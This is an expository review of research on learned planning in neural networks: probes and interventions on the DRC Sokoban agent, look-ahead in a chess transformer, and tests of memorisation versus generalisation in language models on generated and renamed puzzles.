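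The benefit of thinking time can level off even in an agent that certainly plans, such as Thinker, which Chung and colleagues built to plan with a learned model. They trained and tested separate versions with 0, 1, 4, 9 or 19 imagined steps before each real move. With one imagined step, Thinker outperformed an ordinary agent without the model, and nine steps were enough for the best performance. Comparing only the versions with nine and 19 steps would therefore show no benefit from more thinking, although both planned before every move.

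The length of each imagined sequence made little lasting difference either. Thinker normally had to return to the current position after at most five imagined moves. When Chung and colleagues raised this limit to ten, the agent looked further ahead but learned more slowly at first, and its final score hardly changed. MuZero also gained little in Sokoban from a much larger search budget. A test of thinking time is therefore most informative when it includes times too short for even a good planner to finish.

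## Looking for plans inside the network

The two-box level showed that a network that plans can behave exactly like one that follows rules. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) point out in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* that an agent walking towards food could have planned its route, could be deciding at each step from memory, or could be following a simple heuristic.

Bush and colleagues therefore looked inside DRC. They first trained probes, simple classifiers that read one kind of information from a network's internal activations, to decode the agent's future moves. They then watched how these decoded moves changed while the network was computing. Finally, they altered the activations to see whether the agent's behaviour changed to match.

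### Reading future moves square by square

Because DRC's memory is laid out like the board, Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would keep its plans for each square at the matching place in memory. They probed for two facts about every square:

- whether the agent will step onto it later and, if so, from which side it will next do so
- whether the agent will push a box off it later and, if so, in which direction the next push will go

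Each has five possible answers: up, down, left, right or never. The correct answers come from recording what the agent does in the rest of the level.

In the two-box level with the doorway, the box pushes of the correct solution look like this, with `>` for a push to the right and `v` for a push down:

```
#######
#---###
#->>--#
#####v#
#####-#
#######
```

This map doesn't show the order of the pushes, so a fatal plan to push box A first would have the same three arrows. The map of the agent's own steps shows the order here. An agent that walks around A enters the square to the right of A from above, while one that pushes A first enters it from the left.

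Each layer of DRC's memory holds 32 numbers for every square. If g is this list of numbers, the probe gives each answer k the score

score(k) = wₖ · g

and picks the answer with the highest score. It has only 160 weights, so it can hardly work out a route by itself.

Most squares have the answer "never", which makes plain accuracy misleading. If 90% of squares were "never", a probe that always gave this answer would be 90% accurate. Bush and colleagues instead calculated an F1 score for each answer,

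F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and averaged the five. For the answer "up", precision is the share of the probe's "up" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true "up" squares that it finds. The probe that always answers "never" would average only about 0.19.

Probes that read the network's memory did far better than baseline probes trained on the board itself. Giving the memory probes the surrounding 3 by 3 patch hardly improved their scores, although it helped the baseline probes a lot. This suggests that the network stores its predictions for each square at that square.

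The baseline is easy to beat, however, because its probe receives only one square of the board. It can detect a box on that square but not where the targets are. Beating it shows that the network has brought information from elsewhere on the board to that square and put it in a simple form. That information could still come from a rule of thumb that makes the agent's behaviour predictable.

### Watching a plan form

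Bush and colleagues next decoded the whole board after each of the network's three passes per move. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. In one hand-made level, the first decoded route took a box down a corridor to a nearby target. Following that route would have cut the agent off from another box. After a few more passes, a longer route that avoided the corridor replaced it. In other levels, two boxes first had routes to the same target, then one switched to a different target.

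These are selected examples, but a further test measured the same kind of correction. Each level had a corridor with a target at its entrance and another box and target at the far end. The agent started next to a box that it could push straight onto the entrance target, which would block the corridor. Bush and colleagues made 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths and counted how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of them:

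| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

The network needed about four moves' worth of computation, which seems too long if it were only gathering information about distant squares. That would also take longer in longer corridors, but a signal that advances one square per layer update could cross 14 squares in less than two moves' worth. The probes give more direct evidence of planning. In examples with the longest corridor, the agent's decoded path grew backwards from the far box towards the entrance. When the path reached the entrance, the planned first push changed, and the agent moved the near box out of the way instead.

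Decodable plans also appear early in training, over the same period in which thinking steps begin to help. In Taufeeque and colleagues' network, the connections that make competing paths suppress one another formed between about 10 million and 19 million training steps, within the first 1% of training. This agrees with the correlation that Bush and colleagues found in a different network.

### Plans on altered boards

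Bush and colleagues also decoded plans on boards unlike any in training. When they removed the agent from the board, the network still formed routes from boxes to targets, although it sometimes lost them after many steps. We would not expect a rule that only chose the next move to produce such routes when there was no agent to move. The network also formed plans on boards with five or six boxes.

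In another set of levels, a wall appeared during play and blocked the planned route. In all five examples that Bush and colleagues show, the old route disappeared and the network formed a new one around the wall. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three examples and stayed the same in two.

The network seems to treat some routes as finished and stop looking for alternatives. An agent can plan this way and still miss a better route. The blocked routes alone are not enough evidence that the network continually compares all the available paths.

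### Making the agent follow a different plan

To change a plan, Bush and colleagues added the probe's weights for an answer to the network's memory at the chosen square:

new g = g + wₖ.

They made levels with a short route and a long one, on which the agent normally took the short one. At every step, they added "never" to the squares of the short route. They also added a direction to the start of the long route until the agent took it. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In one set of 200 levels the choice was between routes for the agent, and in another set of 200 it was between routes for a box. These are the success rates, with interventions from randomly initialised probes for comparison:

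| Layer | Agent routes | Random probes | Box routes | Random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers marked only the beginning of the long route, so the agent had to find the rest. Using probes, they read a new plan for the whole route from the altered network, so the intervention probably did not just force one move after another.

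The results with random probes are a reason for caution, because disturbing the memory along the short route was sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. Random probes worked about 30% of the time on the agent routes, and their success varied widely from one probe to the next. Each set also contained only 25 separate designs, which Bush and colleagues rotated and reflected to make 200 levels.

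Taufeeque and colleagues objected in 2024 that most of these hand-made levels do not require long-term planning. They trained similar probes on Boxoban's hard levels, leaving out the first five moves of each episode because the plan was still forming. The box probe had an F1 score of 86.4% and correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Some of these moves may have been easy to predict, since a box in a corridor can go only one way.

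Their interventions were also more precise. They raised the score of the chosen direction to a fixed level, set the scores of the other answers to zero, and counted how often the box moved in the chosen direction. The average success rate was 49.3% for box directions but only 7.1% for agent directions.

Some failures occurred because the chosen push would have left a box stuck, and the network did not follow it. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without causing an obvious deadlock. This "best case" was 82.5% for boxes. But three independent attempts that each had a 49.3% chance would produce at least one success

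1 − (1 − 0.493)³ ≈ 87%

of the time, so most of the increase could come from having three attempts.

When the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually found a better plan and followed it. This lowers the measured effect of the interventions, but we would expect it if the network keeps revising its plan. So a probe can find a real plan even when intervening on that plan gives only limited control over the agent.

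### How DRC builds a path

The probes identify planned moves but don't show how the network produces them. Taufeeque and colleagues traced much of this process through the network's weights in their 2025 paper on path channels (ICLR 2026).

DRC(3,3) has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board. The researchers inspected them all and labelled 59 as path channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means the agent will push a box from that square to the right. The other 37 mostly hold the next move or the positions of objects, or have no clear meaning.

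A path starts where the network detects a box or a target. The layers that read the board activate a few squares leading away from the box and a few leading up to the target. The network then extends these pieces with small grids of weights, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels. If r(x) is the value of the "box right" channel at square x, and squares are numbered from left to right, the basic process is

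from a box: r(x) increases in proportion to r(x − 1)
from a target: r(x) increases in proportion to r(x + 1).

The weights that extend a path straight ahead contain part of the rules of movement, because a box pushed right from one square lands on the next. Nobody built a model of Sokoban into the network. Other weights let a path turn by carrying it from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the weights for going straight, so a path tends to turn only when it cannot continue straight.

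Extension alone would continue the path through walls and past targets. Signals from the board and from channels that mark objects prevent this by adding negative values at those places. The weights that extend a path can also carry a negative value back along it, removing its last few squares so that another branch can grow.

Two routes can also leave the same square in different directions. The channels for near-term pushes then suppress one another until only the direction with the highest value stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes and found both in the network at first, but within two moves the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When they removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

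Some boxes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network stores the later pushes in separate long-term channels, which cover moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. Once the earlier push is made, the network transfers the later one to a short-term channel.

To turn a box's path into moves, the network copies the path into channels for the agent, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box to push it. The network then picks out the agent's next step. After each step, the new view of the board erases the completed part of the path.

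### Removing and redirecting paths

If the labels are right, the network should depend more on its path channels than on the others. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by erasing what selected channels had carried over from earlier computation, while letting the network recompute their values from the current board. The share of medium levels solved then fell by these amounts:

| Channels without memory | Drop in levels solved |
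|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 random path channels | 41.3% |

The last two rows compare equal numbers of channels, so the larger drop does not come from erasing more of the network's memory. The 10.5% loss shows that the other channels also carry something useful from step to step.

The researchers also changed the values in individual groups of channels to make the agent take a different move. This worked 86.3% of the time with the box channels and 99.7% of the time with the channels that hold only the next move. The next-move channels are closest to the output and had the most control over behaviour, but they contained no long-term plan, so near-perfect control is not evidence of foresight.

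A separate experiment tested pruning. On a 20 by 20 level, a path growing back from the target took the wrong branch at a fork and hit a wall. A negative value then spread back along that branch, and the other branch grew until it met the path from the box. When the researchers changed the negative values at the wall to positive ones, the network kept the wrong branch and planned a route through the wall.

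They repeated this on cases, taken from 512 levels, in which part of a path had faded next to a square with a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. Short-term paths also fade for other reasons, such as losing to a competing direction, which probably explains some of the difference.

The original network solved the 20 by 20 level but failed on 30 by 30 and 40 by 40 versions because its path signals faded with distance. For example, if a signal kept 90% of its strength at each square, only about 1.5% would remain after 40 squares. Multiplying the weight by 1.2 would raise the 90% to 108%, so the signal would no longer fade.

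Taufeeque and colleagues got the network to solve the 40 by 40 level by scaling up its weights. They give the factor as 1.4 in the main text, but in the appendix they report that 1.2 was enough and show the network caught in a loop on this level at 1.4. The change also affected more than the path-extension weights, and scaling only the path channels worked less well. The experiment supports the idea that fading signals limited the network, but it is weaker evidence that the researchers had isolated exactly the right weights.

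They found similar path-extension weights in four more DRC(3,3) networks trained from different random starting weights. In most of these networks, competing directions also suppressed each other. The mechanism is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, although the same team trained and analysed all five networks.

### The dispute over search

Bush and colleagues describe DRC's method as resembling a parallel search from both ends. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that DRC does not search, partly because they found a plan that changed over time but no competing plans held at once and no sign that each plan was assigned a value.

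The researchers had also used probes to look for separate values for separate plans, but could not find them. A probe that read the whole board's activations accounted for at least 97.7% of the variation in the network's estimate of its future return, while probes that read single squares did worse. The researchers think the whole-board probe was indirectly counting the squares that the agent would step on, a number that almost determines the return.

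Their probes may also have been poorly suited to finding rejected plans. They learned to predict the agent's eventual actions, so detecting a route that the network evaluated and rejected would count as an error.

The work on path channels found some of what was missing. In the level with two equal routes, the network held two candidate plans at once, and one suppressed the other. Obstacles weakened routes and targets strengthened them, so the values on a path acted as a rough evaluation of it. Taufeeque and colleagues compare these values to estimates of how good an action is, but note that the values do not include the penalty for each step.

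In another experiment, the researchers placed two partial paths in the network's memory, one for a route of 13 squares and one for a route of 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route because its signal was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one. The network normally completes a shorter path sooner, so it tends to choose short routes without comparing lengths.

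By the 2024 definition, which requires a choice between competing plans, this is reasonably good evidence that the network searches among routes for a single box. It is not evidence that the network compares complete solutions that move the boxes in different orders, which matters in the two-box level. Taufeeque and colleagues say their account does not explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes. The corridor levels suggest that the network can revise a push to keep a path open for the agent, but nobody has traced that decision through the weights in the same detail.

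The network meets Bush and colleagues' definition of planning even if one describes the whole process as a set of learned heuristics, such as "extend straight ahead" and "erase a path that hits a wall". These rules are not reactive, because they build a sequence of future moves, test it against obstacles and change what the agent does.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and say DRC shows that mesa-optimisers exist, because the network pursues a goal through internal planning. They note that its preference for routes that connect sooner differs from the reward it was trained on. This example is harmless, and the claim depends on counting path strength as a learned measure of value. The experiments provide much more evidence about how the network gets boxes to targets than about whether it represents that goal separately from the routes.

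### Beyond DRC and Sokoban

The ResNet also seems to contain plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe on all its layers together and got an F1 score of 84.5% for future box directions. The probe predicted about 80% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Probes on single layers showed that the plan improved through the early and middle layers. It did not improve as the agent played, because the ResNet keeps no memory between moves.

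This score is close to DRC's 86.4%, although the two probes used levels of different difficulty. The ResNet solves fewer levels than DRC, and a plan that a probe can read is not necessarily a good one. Taufeeque and colleagues' results for the ResNet concern prediction, and Bush and colleagues call their evidence of planning in the ResNet preliminary. The evidence still makes the ResNet's high score on unseen levels a poor example of what an agent can achieve without planning.

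Plans are also unusually easy to look for in Sokoban on a grid, because researchers can guess that a plan will consist of box routes, and DRC's memory has a place for each square. If a network stored its plans in another form, a failed probe would be hard to interpret. Bush and colleagues found signs that a DRC agent in Minipacman plans forwards, over a varying distance, instead of from both ends. Even the same type of network may therefore need different probes in another game.

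Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained a recurrent agent to find food and water and avoid predators in a 96 by 96 world. They could predict its position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead from its internal activity, and took this as a strong indicator of planning. But an agent with regular habits would also be predictable. Training also required the network to track where it was, so its activity would contain some information about position even without a plan. Prediction alone is therefore weaker evidence of planning than the interventions in Sokoban.

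### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero uses a network of a very different design. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and processes the 64 squares much as a language model processes pieces of text. The engine normally combines the network with a tree search, but the network can also choose moves alone. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network on puzzles with one clearly best line of play.

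Researchers made a small change to a position, ran the network on it, and copied the activations for one square into a run on the original position. If this made the network less likely to choose the right move, the square had held important information. The square where the player's move after next would end mattered much more than most others. The researchers also found a part of the network that carried information from this square back to the square of the immediate move.

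*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this analysis to the seventh move, counting both players' moves. Probes could still recover some information about that move, but with low accuracy. The paper also found evidence that the network considers alternative lines, since disrupting the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. The results depended strongly on the type of position. For example, the component that mattered most when the opponent captured on the square of the first move had much less effect in other positions. Look-ahead in one kind of puzzle is therefore weak evidence that the network has a single planning method that works in all positions.

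The most important caution, from Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, is that a network can look ahead and still choose the wrong move. They applied the network's output layers to earlier stages of its computation to see which move it favoured at each stage. In 8,648 puzzles, the network favoured the correct move at some earlier stage but chose a different one at the end. Jenner and colleagues' tests showed that look-ahead was still working in these puzzles.

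The later layers tended to favour safer moves, while many of the correct solutions began with a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change fixed 519 failures but caused 129 new ones, so the preference for safety was sometimes useful. In all 8,648 puzzles, the network played a different move from the one its look-ahead predicted, so the move alone would not have shown that it had looked ahead.

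## Language models on generated puzzles

Researchers know which levels DRC trained on, but they rarely know exactly what a language model trained on, because companies seldom publish their enormous training datasets in full. A puzzle from a public archive may be in the training data along with its solution, so researchers can't assume the model hasn't seen it.

Generating new puzzles after the model is trained is the closest substitute for a held-out set. Researchers can also replace the names in a puzzle with meaningless ones, or change a detail so that the old answer is wrong. The model can't recall the exact solution to a newly generated puzzle, but its training data may still contain a lot about the game, including good strategies.

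Language models also have more ways to work on a puzzle. DRC(3,3) makes nine layer updates per move, whereas a language model can write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, in which it tries out moves and rejects them. If it can run programs, it may pass the puzzle to a solver. Its score then mostly measures whether it can describe the puzzle correctly to the solver, so researchers need to state which tools they allowed.

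Telling a model to write out a search does not always help. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, had small open models keep files of positions to explore, positions already visited and dead ends. Of the eight models that could use the files properly, seven were no more accurate overall than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Larger models and written reasoning improved answers about whether an action was possible and what it would change, but made little difference to judgements about which situations were reachable.

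### A score for memorised puzzles

In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested for memorisation by making small changes to knights-and-knaves puzzles that a model had already solved. In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie.

Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that he and Ann are both knights. If Ann were a knave, Bob would be a knight, so his statement would be true and Ann would also be a knight, which is a contradiction. So Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave. Suppose Bob instead says "at least one of us is a knave". If Bob were a knave, he would be telling the truth, which knaves never do, so Bob is a knight and Ann is a knave. Both versions need the same kind of reasoning but have opposite answers, so a model that has only stored the first answer will get the second version wrong.

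The memorisation score is

score = accuracy × (1 − consistency),

where accuracy is the share of puzzles the model solves and consistency is the share of those that it still solves after the change. If a model solves Ann and Bob's original puzzle but fails the changed one, its score on that puzzle is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. If it solves both, its score is 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. A model that solves 90 of 100 training puzzles, and 60 of those 90 after a change, scores 0.9 × (1 − 60/90) = 0.30.

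A model can get a positive score without memorising anything. One that reasons correctly 80% of the time, independently on each puzzle, would score 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Comparing scores on training puzzles with scores on new ones is therefore more informative. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) two language models on these puzzles, and scores were generally higher on the training puzzles, reaching about 0.5 on those with eight people.

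The same models also got better at new puzzles. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o mini solved almost no eight-person puzzles. After training on 10,000 of them with only the final answers, it solved 52% of new ones, whereas guessing would solve 1 in 256. Training on puzzles with a given number of people also generally improved accuracy on puzzles with a different number.

Memorisation and generalisation can increase together because the memorisation score depends on accuracy as well as consistency. Early in training, a model might solve 40% of its training puzzles and fail 60% of those when they are altered, for a score of 0.24. Later it might solve all of them and fail only 50% when they are altered, for a score of 0.50. Xie and colleagues saw this pattern in Llama 3 8B, which memorised a larger share of puzzles while becoming more consistent on those it solved.

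What a score means also depends on how the puzzle was changed. Models got almost nothing right when the puzzle said that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. They may have failed because of the ordinary associations of the word "knight", as Xie and colleagues suggest, so the low score does not necessarily show that they had memorised particular puzzles.

Without fine-tuning, most of the leading models of 2024 solved at most 11% of eight-person puzzles, but OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, already solved 86%. The low scores are therefore now mainly of historical interest. The finding about fine-tuning remains more relevant, and it became part of a dispute about which training methods lead to memorisation.

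### Supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate example answers, while reinforcement learning (RL) rewards it for good answers of its own. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compares the two on a card game and a visual navigation task. Models trained with SFT seemed to memorise the training rules, while those trained with RL did better when the rules or images changed. SFT was still useful before RL because it stabilised the answer format.

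*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, a reply from October 2025, tests this in Sokoban. Its supervised training set has 3,981 positions from 6 by 6 levels with one box, each with the next move of a successful solution. The tests then rename the commands, for example using 1 for up and 2 for down, or make the levels harder. These are the percentages of levels that one of the two models, Qwen2.5-7B, solved after each kind of training:

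| Training | 6 by 6, one box | Commands renamed as numbers | 10 by 10, one box | 6 by 6, two boxes | 10 by 10, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on moves only | 98 | 0 | 64 | 35 | 19 |
| SFT on moves, varied commands | 91 | 89 | 53 | 33 | 9 |
| SFT with written reasoning | 100 | 80 | 53 | 57 | 28 |
| SFT with reasoning, varied commands | 100 | 98 | 74 | 58 | 40 |
| RL after a short round of SFT | 90 | 69 | 34 | 36 | 10 |

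The model scored zero with renamed commands because it ignored the new instructions and kept using the old commands, though it could still solve the levels. When the researchers told the model to use numbers as commands but had the game accept only the original words, it solved 93% of the levels. When every training example used a new set of random words for the four directions, the model learned to follow the instructions, but its success with the old words fell to zero.

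The evidence for the 2025 claim depends on fixed training prompts. In the reply's experiments, the original SFT training led to the same collapse when the instructions changed, although Qwen2.5-7B kept some of its ability in the card game. With varied commands and written reasoning, SFT did better than RL in every Sokoban test.

This comparison doesn't prove that SFT is better in general. Another model, trained with RL, wrote the reasoning that the SFT models imitated, and the researchers kept only its correct answers. The best SFT results therefore depended partly on RL. The comparison also lacks an RL run with varied commands. The researchers chose the best saved version of each model by its average test score, which probably makes all the results somewhat too high.

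RL also beat SFT on one of the harder tests of a card game in which the player combines the numbers on the cards to make 24. With five cards instead of four, the Llama model solved 37% of the puzzles after RL and 23% after the best version of SFT. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the difference between the methods to their training data, and tries to improve SFT by filtering its examples.

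### New layouts and new tasks

*Cogito, Ergo Ludo* also uses RL to train the language model in its agent, CEL, which writes its own rulebook. CEL did nearly as well on 32 unseen layouts per game as on its training layouts. Its success rate fell from 53.5% to 50.4% in Minesweeper, and from 97.3% to 93.8% in Frozen Lake, where the player must cross a grid without falling into holes. The comparison does not include Sokoban, where CEL reached 84% on 6 by 6 levels with one box.

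With only 32 layouts per game, a moderate gap could go unnoticed. The researchers attribute the result to understanding rather than memorisation, but CEL's notes on Minesweeper include rules of thumb that work just as well on new layouts, such as not starting with edge and corner squares. CEL also looks only one move ahead. In the two-box level, it would have to detect from the position after the first push that A could never get out of B's way.

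A test on a different game gives better evidence that CEL learned something general. After training on Frozen Lake, it reached 46.9% in Minesweeper with its weights frozen and only its written notes able to change. The original model scored 25.8% even when given the rules. Memorised Frozen Lake layouts would not help in Minesweeper, but more careful reasoning or better use of notes could.

In a larger study of transfer, however, training on one task usually made a model worse at others. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, used RL to train a Llama model on one of four tasks and tested it on the other three. The model had already learned from examples of all the tasks except Sokoban. These are its success rates on tasks it was not training on:

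| RL training | Household tasks | Web shopping | Science laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 38.3% | 18.0% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 13.0% |
| Household tasks | – | 30.5% | 10.0% |
| Web shopping | 17.0% | – | 13.8% |
| Science laboratory | 19.8% | 35.8% | – |

Sokoban training raised the model's Sokoban score by 35.7 points but lowered its scores on all three other tasks. Liu and colleagues say that Sokoban training generalises better to the science tasks than household training does, which in the table means that the science scores fell less. They suggest that training tasks with more planning and more information to process preserve other abilities better, but four tasks are too few to establish this. These results do not show whether the model learned to plan in Sokoban, because it could have learned a way of planning that works only there.

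The study also complicates the claim that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only memorises. Sokoban training cut the shopping score from 34.4% to 15.0% in a version of the model without the extra supervised examples, but the drop was much smaller with them. The examples therefore made such skills more durable, though the model lost more of its Sokoban skill when it later trained on something else.

### Long answers and impossible puzzles

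In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models failed completely on large enough versions of puzzles such as Tower of Hanoi and river crossing. Critics replied that some of these tests could not measure reasoning.

Tower of Hanoi involves moving a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 32,767 for 15 discs. Even at five tokens (short pieces of text) per move, a full answer would need more than 160,000 tokens, so a model could run out of space even if it had learned the method. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross under the puzzle's rules if the boat holds three.

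Tower of Hanoi is also a weak test of planning because repeating a simple pattern solves it at any size. The levels in *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) have the same weakness, because the model pushes one box along a straight corridor and never has to choose between plans. Three older models, including DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5-mini, did much worse when the solution was longer than about 25 to 30 moves. Monti and colleagues think the main problem was counting the squares. Even with a 2% chance of losing count at each square, a model would succeed about 60% of the time in a corridor of 25 squares and 13% of the time in one of 100.

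GPT-5-mini did only modestly better when it could describe each corridor in a formal language and pass the description to a planning program. It made only seven syntax errors in 320 runs. Most of its failures came from valid descriptions of the wrong level, and the solutions often stopped before the box reached the target.

### Frontier models and renamed puzzles

More capable models have since produced valid plans of several hundred steps. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested models on 360 new puzzles, 45 from each of eight types used in a 2023 planning competition. Each model received the rules in a formal language and had one attempt, without tools. A separate program checked every plan. The researchers also replaced all the names of actions, objects and relations with random strings, so that an instruction such as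 "push box3 left" might become "qzt k81 vfe". A revised version of the paper adds results for Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Solver | All puzzles, normal names (of 360) | All puzzles, random names (of 360) | Sokoban, normal names (of 45) | Sokoban, random names (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 15 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 15 | 7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 | 10 | 0 |
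| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 22 | 22 |

Scorpion Maidu is a conventional planning program that won part of the 2023 competition. It had 30 minutes per puzzle, and changing the names used in a puzzle doesn't affect its performance. Newer language models have appeared since these tests, so the scores probably understate what the best ones can do now.

The puzzles were much larger than those in earlier tests of language models. The Blocksworld puzzles had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in a common older collection. The Sokoban levels had up to 78 boxes, and the longest solution that the planning program LAMA found took 860 steps. GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps for a puzzle about moving passengers by lift.

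The total still mixes puzzles that require planning with puzzles that a simple rule can solve. Spanner is one of the puzzles a simple rule can solve, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 Spanner puzzles with normal names. Sokoban is a better test of foresight, and Gemini was still behind the planning program on it.

A model that does worse when a puzzle's names are replaced with random ones may have relied on memorised solutions, or it may have had trouble reading the puzzle. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, the same 40 Blocksworld puzzles with different shares of the action and relation names replaced. It solved 67.5% with the normal names and 40.0% with all of them replaced. The shortest solutions stayed the same, so the puzzles were no harder in principle. The extra failures came from malformed or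 impossible actions, which suggests that the model had trouble applying the rules under unfamiliar names, so the drop is only weak evidence that it had memorised plans.

A small drop is also hard to interpret, because a model may recognise a game despite the new names. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, disguised tic-tac-toe as a game about numbers. Players take turns choosing from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. The connection becomes clear when the numbers are in a square whose rows, columns and diagonals all add up to 15:

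```
2 7 6
9 5 1
4 3 8
```

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in 92% of its reasoning summaries for this game. When Rada and Lisý added 5 to every number and changed the winning total to 30, the model named it in only 26%, yet 99% of its moves were still optimal. Memorised tic-tac-toe strategies therefore probably don't explain all of its success, though it may sometimes have recognised tic-tac-toe without naming it. GPT-5 nano's share of optimal moves fell from 88% in ordinary tic-tac-toe to 79% in the version with larger numbers.

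Corrêa and colleagues also checked whether Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the puzzles with random names. In its written reasoning, it consistently identified Sokoban and three other types, but never the remaining four. The random names reduced the number of puzzles it solved by seven in each group, out of 104 for the types it recognised and 141 for those it did not. If recognition explained its success, its score should have fallen more on the types it did not recognise. Recall of familiar games is therefore unlikely to explain most of its success, but it could still have used general rules of thumb.

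Plan length can help distinguish planning from following a simple rule. Suppose a Blocksworld puzzle starts with a tower of ten blocks, and the goal is to swap the top two. Taking the whole tower apart and rebuilding it takes 18 moves, while the shortest solution takes four. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro consistently found highly efficient plans and maintained its performance when the researchers disguised the task. In its written reasoning, the model listed which blocks had to move before others. Corrêa and colleagues, however, found that Gemini often took everything apart and rebuilt it, even when part of a tower could have stayed in place. A valid Blocksworld plan from such a model may therefore come from working out which blocks need to move or from applying a rule that works on every tower.
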